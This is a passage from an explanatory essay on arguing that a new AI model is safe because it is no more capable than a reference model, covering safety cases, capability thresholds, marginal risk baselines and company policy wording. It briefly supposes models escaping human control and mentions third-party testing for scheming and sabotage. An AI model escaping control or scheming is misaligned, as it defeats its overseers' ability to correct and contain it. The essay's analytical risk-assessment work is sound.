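# Arguing that a new AI model is safe because it is no more capable than one already released

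## The argument and the terms it uses

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models that anyone can download and run. Part of its reasoning was that on most of its tests of dangerous biological ability, some other downloadable model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025).

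In a comparative inability argument, a developer claims that a new model is acceptable because it is no more capable of dangerous things than a named earlier model, the reference model. Google and Anthropic have argued this way about models that they keep on their own servers. The argument grew out of two older ideas, the safety case and the inability argument.

### Safety cases and inability arguments

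*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear, aviation and self-driving car industries already use them. Safety cases developed in response to industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly assured safety by following fixed design rules, which critics said gave them little reason to examine the safety of a system as a whole.

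Buhl and colleagues sketch the four parts of a safety case for an imaginary AI model. The objective is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, for instance that users reach the model through an online account and that the software around it improves by no more than a year's worth. The arguments are claims which, if true, mean that the model meets the objective. The evidence is whatever supports those claims, such as test reports and expert consultations. Reviewers start from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so the developer must show that it is safe. Good test results are not enough for a safety case without an explanation of why they show that the model meets the objective.

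*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make for an AI system's safety into four families. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer concedes that the system might be able to, and relies on the measures around it to prevent a catastrophe. A trustworthiness argument relies on the system behaving well reliably. In a deference argument, AI advisers that have earned trust vouch for the system. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to start with inability arguments and move down this list as their systems grow stronger.

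The usual inability argument depends on showing that a model falls below a set level of capability. Developers mostly use a capability threshold, the point at which a model's dangerous abilities require stronger protection under the company's own policy. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats, beyond what they would have had anyway. Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, it sets them by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determining the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways.

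Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and to deploy it. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

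Reaching a threshold triggers stronger safeguards, which are measures that limit misuse of a model. For models that it treats as having CB-1 capabilities, Anthropic runs classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time, controls who may be exempted from them, and pays outsiders who find ways around them. Refusal training and account bans are safeguards too. An inability argument cannot rely on any of these safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) states the claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards".

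The tester has to find out what the model can do when its safeguards don't interfere and someone works to get the best performance from it. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve careful prompting, tools such as a web browser, or further training. The model may turn out to be far more capable than it appeared without elicitation. On one set of questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but a version that OpenAI's researchers had trained to comply, and trained further in biology, beat the human expert baseline. Clymer and colleagues regard supervised fine-tuning, which is extra training on worked examples of the task, as the best elicitation method. If a model still fails after it, that is strong evidence that the model can't do the task, at least by the approaches the examples demonstrate.

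Goemans and colleagues, who come from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, worked the whole argument through for cyberattacks. Their template runs in three steps:

1. The developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. One of theirs is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer needs to examine only the easiest ones, because a model that cannot help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.
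2. The developer turns each risk model into proxy tasks that testers can score. For cyberattacks these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Experts or baseline experiments have to confirm that skill at the exercise tracks skill at the real thing.
3. Testers run the model on the tasks, either automatically or by watching people work with its help. The argument succeeds if the non-expert with the model still performs below the next tier of attacker, whom the template calls a cybersecurity apprentice.

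The developer must also state and defend the assumptions that connect the steps, for instance that the list of risk models has no important gaps. Few companies write all this out, but AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the institute's summary of the work, describes this reasoning as the implicit argument behind any use of capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

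### Replacing the threshold with another model

The comparative argument compares a new model with another model instead of with a capability threshold. Google used it in December 2025 for Gemini 3 Flash. The company had tested Gemini 3 Pro in full and found that it reached none of the critical capability levels. Because Flash was less capable than Pro, Google concluded in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* that Flash was unlikely to reach any of those levels either, and relied on the results for Pro.

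Google's reasoning still relies on the threshold, because Google tested Pro against it. OpenAI, by contrast, compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models to show that people could already get similar capabilities elsewhere, whether or not those other models were safe. But OpenAI also checked gpt-oss against a threshold. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI considered whether attackers could push the larger model up to the High threshold by further training, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, and answered no to both.

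Comparison can also be a reason to treat a model as above a threshold. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Claude Sonnet 5 had reached CB-1. But Sonnet 5 was broadly more capable than Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already treated, as a precaution, as having CB-1 capabilities, so it applied the same protections to Sonnet 5.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Two ways of measuring risk lie behind the two kinds of argument. Absolute risk is the total chance and size of harm, with no baseline to compare it with. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds relative to a stated baseline:

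marginal risk = risk with the new model released − risk under the baseline

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of some AI-assisted disaster is 20 in 10,000 with the models already available and would be 21 in 10,000 after one more release. The absolute risk after the release is then 21 in 10,000, and the marginal risk of the release is 1 in 10,000. If the baseline is instead the technology of 2023, and the chance with that technology was 5 in 10,000, the marginal risk of the same model is 16 in 10,000.

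A marginal risk figure means little unless the developer names the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines for AI developers: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Major developers already use marginal risk evaluations to inform their decisions, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

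Working with a difference in risk is appealing because absolute risk is hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and that there is little empirical evidence on which to base an estimate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that where historical data are thin, analysts may have to rely on expert judgement, and that nobody has worked out well how to use it for the most advanced AI. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk for their cyber template because they thought a numerical one would suggest a rigour that the field did not have.

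A little algebra shows how much a comparison lets the developer skip. Let *N* be the number of serious attempts per year to cause some harm with a model's help, and let *p(c)* be the chance that an attempt succeeds when the model has capability *c*. The expected number of successes is *N × p(c)*. To estimate it, the developer needs *N*, which nobody observes directly, and *p(c)*, which nobody can safely test. To show that the new model is no worse than the reference model, the developer needs neither number. If *N* is the same for both models, and if extra capability never makes an attacker less likely to succeed, then

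*c*(new) ≤ *c*(reference) implies *N × p(c*(new)*)* ≤ *N × p(c*(reference)*)*

whatever *N* and *p* happen to be. What remains is to show that the new model's capability is no higher, and for that the developer can put both models through the same tests.

Comparison is also convenient for people who work on much more ordinary risks. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Checking either one against the right answers is often impossible, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to establish or never become known. They argue that it is more practical to estimate the difference between the two.

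Comparison also saves work. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic ran only automated evaluations on Claude Sonnet 5, saying that the model does not push the capability frontier. It did not run expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous help, or uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it.

### Who makes the argument, and who reads it

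Closed developers, who keep their models on their own servers and sell access, use the comparison mostly for updated models or smaller ones, such as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. On the risk that AI might automate top-level research, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 5 is significantly less capable than Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, neither of which had crossed Anthropic's threshold. An updated model is naturally compared with its previous version. In 2026 Google evaluated Gemini 3.7 Flash and found that it reached none of Google's capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* then reported that the successor had no meaningful new capabilities.

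The argument can also apply to a strong new model. Claude Opus 5 set new records on several outside benchmarks, but Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) that the model was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable general-access model. Anthropic also judged that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5.

Developers of open-weight models use the comparison for a different reason. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. OpenAI's gpt-oss is one example. After release, the developer cannot revoke access or add protections, and a determined attacker can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI write that they therefore gave more weight than in earlier releases to differential harm, meaning the change in malicious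 capabilities relative to existing technology. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the comparison for open-weight releases generally, with existing tools and proprietary models as the baseline. It also recommends a lighter evaluation for a model well below the most capable proprietary models, and outside audits and continuous monitoring for one that exceeds them.

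People inside the company review these arguments first. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests on gpt-oss and concluded that the model did not reach High, even after hostile fine-tuning. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model affects the company's published risk assessment. Buhl and colleagues describe a fuller process that other industries follow, in which the developer writes the safety case, an independent third party such as an auditor reviews it, and the decision-makers (a board of directors or a regulator) receive both the case and the review. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

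Regulators have a growing part in these arguments. Ziosi and colleagues note that the European Union's rules require companies to explain, in a report on the model, why they are going ahead with a release. Members of the public also read the published documents, and some of them reason by comparison too. The LessWrong review *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* answers most of the usual questions about a new model by observing that Sonnet 5 does not advance the frontier, so robust data on its level of capability already exist.

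## Stating the claim and choosing the reference model

A developer that calls its new model "no more capable than model X" may be making either of two arguments. The inherited-safety argument is that X was acceptably safe, so the new model is too. The no-added-risk argument is that people can already get the same help from X, so releasing the new model adds little risk, whether or not X was safe. Evidence for one argument often doesn't support the other, so it helps to write out the premises before choosing the reference model.

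### The two forms, premise by premise

The inherited-safety form runs:

1. The reference model's risk was acceptable.
2. In each dangerous domain, the new model is no more capable than the reference model.
3. Nothing else about the new model, or about the way the developer releases it, raises the risk.
4. Therefore the new model's risk is acceptable.

The capability premise must hold in each domain separately. A model with a lower average score than its reference across many tests may still be better at finding software vulnerabilities, in which case the argument fails for cyberattacks even if it holds for biological weapons. The premise about everything else covers factors such as price, the number of users, the strength of the safeguards and whether outsiders can download the weights.

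The word "acceptable" also needs a definition, which few developers have provided. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the catastrophic-risk policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

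The no-added-risk form runs:

1. The people who might misuse the new model can already get the same capability from an existing one.
2. If the developer withheld the new model, they would use the existing one.
3. Therefore releasing the new model changes the risk little.

This argument shows only that withholding the new model would achieve little, not that the model is safe. Suppose that every attacker uses the most capable model available, and call its capability *c\**. By the formula in the previous section, the expected number of successful attacks a year is *N × p(c\*)*. Releasing a new model that is no more capable leaves that number unchanged, but the number could be tiny or enormous, and the argument does not establish which.

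Even that depends on attackers behaving as the argument assumes. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level, and the same conditions apply to a new release:

- **Awareness.** Attackers know that the existing model can help them. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, since information about dangerous capabilities may not be public.
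- **Low switching costs.** Attackers can move to the existing model with little trouble. This is questionable too, especially if they would have to move from a hosted service to a model they must run themselves.
- **No complementarities.** Attackers gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely to hold, because two models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone.

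A new model can increase risk without being more capable than an existing one if more people know about it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 groups attempt a certain attack each year. Seventy of them know about an existing open-weight model, use it, and succeed 2% of the time. The other 30 don't know about it, work without AI, and succeed 0.5% of the time. The expected number of successes is 70 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.005 = 1.55 a year. If a famous company then releases an equally capable model, and all 100 groups use one or the other, the expected number rises by 29% to 100 × 0.02 = 2.

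The premise that people would otherwise use the existing model matters less for unintended harms, because these may grow with each additional system or user. Williams and colleagues give the example of bad health advice, which reaches more people as more people use poorly protected models. They also consider two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes is close to 2%.

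### What goes wrong when the forms are mixed

Suppose a company shows that its new model is no better at biology than an open-weight model anyone can download, and concludes that its own model is safe. The inherited-safety form of the argument supports that conclusion only if the reference model's risk was acceptable. The company has not shown this, because the fact that people can download a model is no evidence that anyone should have released it.

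The forum post *marginal risk is bs* criticizes marginal risk by analogy with a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous for research, with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month. The laboratory would be no safer if others were equally careless, and a second one like it would add to the danger because it wouldn't replace the first. The analogy is weaker against the claim that a new model adds no risk of misuse, because a second model may substitute for the first. Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity occasionally consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low when several already work with the same virus. But that research is strictly regulated.

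A company can also mix the forms the other way round, by comparing a new open-weight model with its own hosted model, which it had judged acceptable, and concluding that publishing the weights adds no risk. The premise that attackers can already get the capability is false here, because the hosted model has safeguards that restrict their access to it. If the company had judged the hosted model acceptable because of those safeguards, the inherited-safety form fails too, because its premise that nothing else about the release raises the risk is also false.

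A developer can use both forms for one model if it keeps them apart, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Six possible reference models

**The developer's own previous version** is the natural choice for an update. The developer has its weights, test results and record in use, so it can run both models through the same tests and has some evidence of whether the old one did harm. This suits the inherited-safety form of the claim but is a poor fit for the no-added-risk form, because the developer of a hosted model decides whether the old version stays available. If the old version is dangerous, the developer has to justify keeping it available and can't simply cite its availability as a reason to release the new one.

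Some policies include a version of the inheritance step. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model with "non-material" modifications is presumed to keep the risk rating of the model it is based on, with at least equivalent safeguards. The presumption covers even non-material modifications that increase dangerous capabilities, such as light further training or new tools. That is looser than "no more capable", and a lot depends on what Meta counts as material. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company repeats its first round of capability tests if further training used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. This rule is easy to apply, but a small amount of well-chosen training could improve a model in one dangerous domain without triggering new tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has a broader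 list of triggers, including material changes to training data, architecture, tool use and the way the developer releases the model.

**The developer's stronger current model** is the usual reference for a smaller or cheaper one, as Gemini 3 Pro was for Gemini 3 Flash. It also suits the inherited-safety form, and a wide gap in ability leaves room for some error in the tests. It can support the no-added-risk form, but only for people who already have access to the stronger model on similar terms. If only vetted customers can use the stronger model, the argument doesn't cover the general public.

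**A rival's closed model** is a poor reference for either form of the claim. To claim inherited safety, the developer would need evidence that the rival's model was acceptably safe, and the rival holds most of that evidence. Williams and colleagues point out that public model cards and press releases may be exaggerated or rely on tests that are not comparable. Even a developer's own model can be hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still working out whether the model had passed the threshold for the stronger protections it applied. Rivals sometimes test each other's models, which would help. To claim no added risk, the developer has to show what attackers can get from the rival's model despite its safeguards, and the rival may strengthen those safeguards or withdraw the model.

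**An open-weight model** is the best reference for the no-added-risk form, because the developer can download it, strip out its refusals and test it as an attacker would, and its release can't be undone. For inherited safety, it works only if somebody has separately shown that its risk was acceptable. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* makes a no-added-risk claim for two models, Inkling and Inkling Small. The company had outside organisations test them, including FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks and Apollo Research for behaviours such as scheming and sabotage. They found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models already allow or, "where relevant", no meaningfully weaker safeguards. A finding about safeguards is much weaker evidence than a finding about capabilities, because anyone with the weights can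 train the safeguards away, a point Thinking Machines itself makes about refusals.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts the logic of such comparisons, but notes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects making each open-weight release depend on a comparison with the previous one, because the total risk could keep growing.

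**The state of the world at a fixed past date**, such as 2023, is a baseline made up of everything people could use at the time. It doesn't change when a rival releases something reckless. A developer could in principle make an inherited-safety argument with the world of 2023 in place of a reference model, claiming that society tolerated the risk then and that the new model doesn't raise it. But a strong 2026 model can do far more than anything available in 2023, so the capability premise would nearly always fail. The no-added-risk form of the argument depends on what attackers can use today, which a past baseline doesn't show. The baseline is better suited to measuring how much help a model gives than to showing that it gives no more than before.

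**No AI at all** is stricter still. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts first estimate each parameter of a risk scenario for a world without language models, mostly from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. Experts in the field then review the numbers, and the analysts estimate how much language models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the idea to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses, comparing a world in which AI brings attackers no significant benefit with one in which every attacker in the scenario uses it fully. Neither form can use this baseline for a model that gives any real help. The baseline also doesn't fit loss-of-control scenarios, which can't happen without AI.

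### Baselines before and after modern AI

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen sort baselines into two kinds in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. A comparison with no AI or with the technology of a fixed past date is therefore pre-AI, while a comparison with a rival's model, an open-weight model, or a model of the developer's own that people already use is post-AI.

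Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used. The choice can matter a lot, since in the invented example from the previous section, the same model's marginal risk was sixteen times larger on one baseline than on the other. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which kind of baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable, because small increases in risk measured against a post-AI baseline can add up.

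A single company can be inconsistent in its choice of reference point. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, described its members' approaches. At the time, Anthropic compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, but when deciding which safeguards to require, it allowed itself to consider what other developers were doing. There may be good reasons for this, but a reader who saw only one of the two comparisons would misjudge the policy.

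The Forum sees drawbacks to both fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline is consistent and clear, but it could handicap a careful developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A moving baseline reflects real-world changes, but one irresponsible release can shift it for everybody. The Forum left the question open and suggested that companies harmonise their practice. Ziosi and colleagues still found developers using a mixture of baselines in 2026.

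According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), it is often unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company's own systems count or only its competitors'. The paper recommends measuring marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for dangers that AI creates. It also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. A developer that reports "5% more risk than the reference model" therefore tells readers very little unless it also states how large the reference model's risk is.

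### How Meta, Microsoft and Amazon word the comparison

Company policies state the comparison in a phrase or two, and small differences in wording determine which existing models a company can use to justify a new one. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in force in 2026, replaced its 2025 policy. Microsoft updated its policy in February 2026, and Amazon published its framework in February 2025.

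| Policy | Wording | Do other AI models count in the baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Would the model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario? | Yes |
| Meta, in force in 2026 | Would it "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario? | No, when Meta decides which outcomes the policy covers |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Uplift over available tools, "including currently available open-weights models" | Yes |
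| Amazon, 2025 | "Material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools" | Unclear |

Meta's 2025 wording came close to making the no-added-risk form a threshold. Williams and colleagues quote its definition, under which a model reached the critical level if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide a small group through building a weapon. Read literally, the definition puts neither model at the critical level, because the group could use the other one, even though the group can now build the weapon. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test in practice.

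Meta's newer policy uses "substantially contribute" for its high level, a standard a model can meet even if other models could contribute as much. The policy still uses "uniquely enable" in one of the two routes to the critical level, for a deployment whose risk Meta can't mitigate. Meta also changed what counts as a new danger. Under the earlier policy, as the Frontier Model Forum described it, an outcome was "net new" if people could not already achieve it with existing tools, including other frontier models. Now the test is whether people could achieve it with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. In Alaga and Chen's terms, Meta moved from a post-AI baseline to a pre-AI one.

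The same change shows up in Meta's cyber scenarios. The earlier text, reproduced in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), compared the cost of an AI-run attack with the price of services on the black market. The newer text compares the attack with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". Criminals who sell hacking services can use AI too, so the black-market price would have fallen as models improved, making the old test harder to fail. Meta still compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, its own and other companies', and plans to publish their results alongside the new model's, but the comparison now serves as context for the rating.

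Microsoft rates models low, medium, high or critical, based partly on whom the model would help. A model is high-risk for biological weapons if it gives meaningful uplift to someone with a science education who wants to make a known weapon, or to a PhD-level expert who wants to make a novel one. Microsoft then compares the model with open-weight models in what it calls a holistic risk assessment. In the 2025 text this assessment would "inform" the rating, but Microsoft changed the wording in 2026 to "may also inform", which gives it more discretion. Because the baseline includes AI models that are already available, it changes over time. A model's marginal uplift could shrink from one assessment to the next simply because another company had released an open-weight model.

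Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also specifies the actor. It is uplift that would let someone who is not a subject-matter expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The word "tools" leaves the baseline ambiguous. Amazon's only example is internet search, which suggests a pre-AI baseline, but a rival's chatbot is also a publicly available tool. Amazon measures uplift partly through controlled trials, and the result depends on what the group without the model may use. A strong model will show large uplift over a group limited to a search engine, but could show almost none over a group allowed to use any chatbot on the market.

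According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, most uplift studies have used internet search as the baseline, implicitly or explicitly. The paper suggests that comparing a model with other available language models could be valuable if the question is what one particular release adds. This distinction is sensible, as long as the developer reports which comparison it made.

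### The case for relative assessment, and where it stops

The MARIA framework of Chen and colleagues is a fairly complete attempt to assess risk by comparison alone. Evaluators often lack the right answers to check a system against, sometimes because the organisation could easily collect them but chooses not to. It may, for example, prefer not to track how well its human reviewers perform. MARIA therefore compares the new system with the old one on risks such as reliability, security, fairness and privacy. Evaluators can check which system gives more stable answers when someone repeats or rewords a question, which scores higher on standard tests, or which wins when the two play structured games against each other, such as trying to persuade one another. One system dominates another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluators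 declare the systems incomparable and state which further tests could settle the matter.

The dominance rule is useful for the comparative inability argument. If a new model is weaker than its reference at biology but stronger at hacking, the two are incomparable under the rule, not "about as capable", and the developer needs a different argument that the new model's hacking ability is safe.

MARIA's limits come mostly from the setting it was built for, in which an organisation replaces an existing process with an AI system. Chen and colleagues assume that the existing process has acceptable risk, and acknowledge that people usually think so because it hasn't caused a major failure or because nobody has a better alternative. Those reasons may be good enough for an office procedure that has been used for years, but they are much weaker for an AI model released a few months ago, where the possible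 harm is a rare catastrophe that might not have happened yet. Anyone using the inherited-safety form therefore needs to argue that the reference model's risk is acceptable rather than assume it.

Whether the new model replaces the old one also matters. When an office swaps its old process for a new one, as in MARIA's setting, the total change in risk is the difference between the risks of the two processes. A released model, however, usually joins the models already in use. A developer comes closest to MARIA's setting when it retires the previous version on the day it launches the next.

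Some of MARIA's methods also require that neither system learned from the other's data, since otherwise agreement between them proves little. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs breaks that condition. The evidence that the framework works is also limited. The case study is about whether a language model could replace one of the two people who score each application at an organisation, where a third person steps in if the two scores differ by too much. It covers only the first two of MARIA's four phases. Chen and colleagues left the later steps, which calibrate the measurements and combine them into a verdict, for future work.

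### A claim written properly

A reader can check a comparative claim only if it names the domain of harm, the actor, the exact version of the reference model, the date of the comparison and how each model can be accessed. Thinking Machines' statement about "existing open-weight models" is a reasonable summary for a release post, but it does not identify those models or whom they might help. Stating which form the argument takes would also keep readers from confusing "safe" with "no worse than what is out there".

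Here is an inherited-safety claim for two imaginary models:

> On 1 October 2026, Model A version 2.1 gave people with an undergraduate science degree no more help in making known biological weapons than Model A version 2.0 did, when we tested both with their safeguards off and put equal effort into elicitation. We offer both only through our hosted service, with the same classifiers, account checks and price. We judged the risk of version 2.0 acceptable in March 2026, for the reasons in our published report.

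A no-added-risk claim for an open-weight release needs different support:

> On 1 October 2026, Model B version 1.0 gave criminals with moderate technical skill no more help finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than Model C version 3.0 did, after we removed the refusals from both and trained both further on hacking tasks. Anyone has been able to download Model C since June 2026. Criminal groups already use it, and it runs on the same hardware as Model B. We therefore expect releasing Model B to add little to the risk of such attacks. We do not claim that either model is safe.

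## Showing that the reference model was itself safe

Suppose a company argues that model 3 is safe because it is no more capable than model 2, and that model 2 was safe because it was no more capable than model 1. Both comparisons may be correct. Writing *R* for a model's risk, the company has then shown that

*R*(model 3) ≤ *R*(model 2) ≤ *R*(model 1)

but it hasn't compared any of these risks with an acceptable level, so all three models could be far too dangerous. To finish the argument, the company needs an anchor: one model in the chain whose risk it can show to be acceptable with evidence that doesn't come from a comparison with another AI model. The anchor can sit anywhere in the chain. If the company assesses model 2 properly, model 3 inherits the result and model 1 no longer matters.

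Without an anchor, the inherited-safety form fails because its first premise, that the reference model was safe, is unsupported. The no-added-risk form doesn't need that premise, so it still holds, though its conclusion is weaker. But this form can't justify every release in the chain. The first developer to make the capability public could not have used it, because attackers had nothing equivalent to fall back on.

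Some chains of comparison are short and end with a model that was tested directly. Google's argument for Gemini 3 Flash, for example, compares it with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had tested against its critical capability levels. Developers also justify the reference model in other ways, such as by citing a record of use without reported problems or a rule that accepts older models.

### A full assessment against thresholds

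A full assessment is the best evidence that the reference model was safe, but it can go out of date even though the model's weights stay the same. One reason is that testers get better at eliciting a model's capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sets its threshold at 50% on a set of hacking exercises, and that the reference model scored 30% in its original assessment. A year later the developer tests the reference model and a new model with better tools, and they score 58% and 55%. The new model is still no more capable than the reference model, but both are now above the threshold. A developer that reruns the comparison therefore has to check the reference model against the threshold again, with the same tools.

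Test results can depend heavily on how much effort the testers make. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests that the research group Epoch AI ran on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six successive releases of the Firefox browser. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in all, including the cost of building a realistic test environment, and after that each successful attack cost about $1,000. A tester with a much smaller budget could easily have stopped early and reported that the model couldn't attack Firefox. Epoch also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser, where the model failed. Ament and colleagues caution that this failure isn't strong evidence of safety, because better prompts might succeed.

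Open-weight models pose a further problem because other people can continue training them. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, assessed GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Z.ai then built GLM-5.3 on the same base model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. By August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5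 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

CAISI's July assessment still fairly described GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it, but it was a poor guide to what a well-funded group could make by training the model further. An assessment of an open-weight model can serve as a reference point only if the testers did such training themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Even then, it covers only about as much training as they tried.

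Thresholds also change, so a rating under Meta's 2025 policy doesn't settle how Meta would rate the same model under its newer policy. The 2025 policy also counted rival models in its baseline, so a rating under it could itself rest on a comparison. In that case, using the rating as an anchor would make the argument circular again. Before relying on an old rating, a reviewer should check whether the developer reached it by comparing its model with rival models.

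### Claude Opus 4 and the undetermined reference model

Sometimes a developer runs a full assessment and still can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Williams and colleagues quote the company as saying that capability evaluations are "inherently challenging" and that it "takes longer to determine their status" as models approach higher thresholds.

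This was a reasonable precaution, but it makes Opus 4 a bad reference model for an inability argument. A new model that is no more capable than Opus 4 is guaranteed to be below the threshold only if Opus 4 was below it. As long as nobody knows whether it was, a developer can't use the comparison to rule out that the new model has crossed the threshold.

What a developer may conclude depends on both the reference model's status and the direction of the comparison:

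| Status of the reference model | New model is no more capable | New model is at least as capable |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to be below the threshold | Below the threshold | Unknown, needs its own tests |
| Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined, and at least as likely to be above |
| Shown to be above the threshold | Unknown, needs its own tests | Above the threshold |

Only the top row allows a developer to rule out dangerous capability by comparison. The middle row can still justify precautions, as it did for Claude Sonnet 5.

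A model can also serve as the reference when it is unclear whether it has crossed a capability threshold, if its protections would make it safe either way. Suppose Anthropic had good evidence that Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections was acceptably safe even if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could then conclude the same about a later model that is no more capable and has protections at least as strong. But this argument would depend on how well the protections work, and Williams and colleagues observe that companies appear to lack rigorous frameworks for evaluating their own safeguards. The argument also wouldn't cover an open-weight model.

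### What a quiet record can exclude

Developers may instead point out that people have used the reference model for months and nothing terrible has happened. This is evidence of safety, and simple statistics can show how strong it is.

Suppose that catastrophes involving the model happen at random, at a constant average rate of *λ* a month. The chance of seeing none in *T* months is *e*^(−*λT*). The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of *λ* at which so quiet a record would occur only 5% of the time:

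*e*^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

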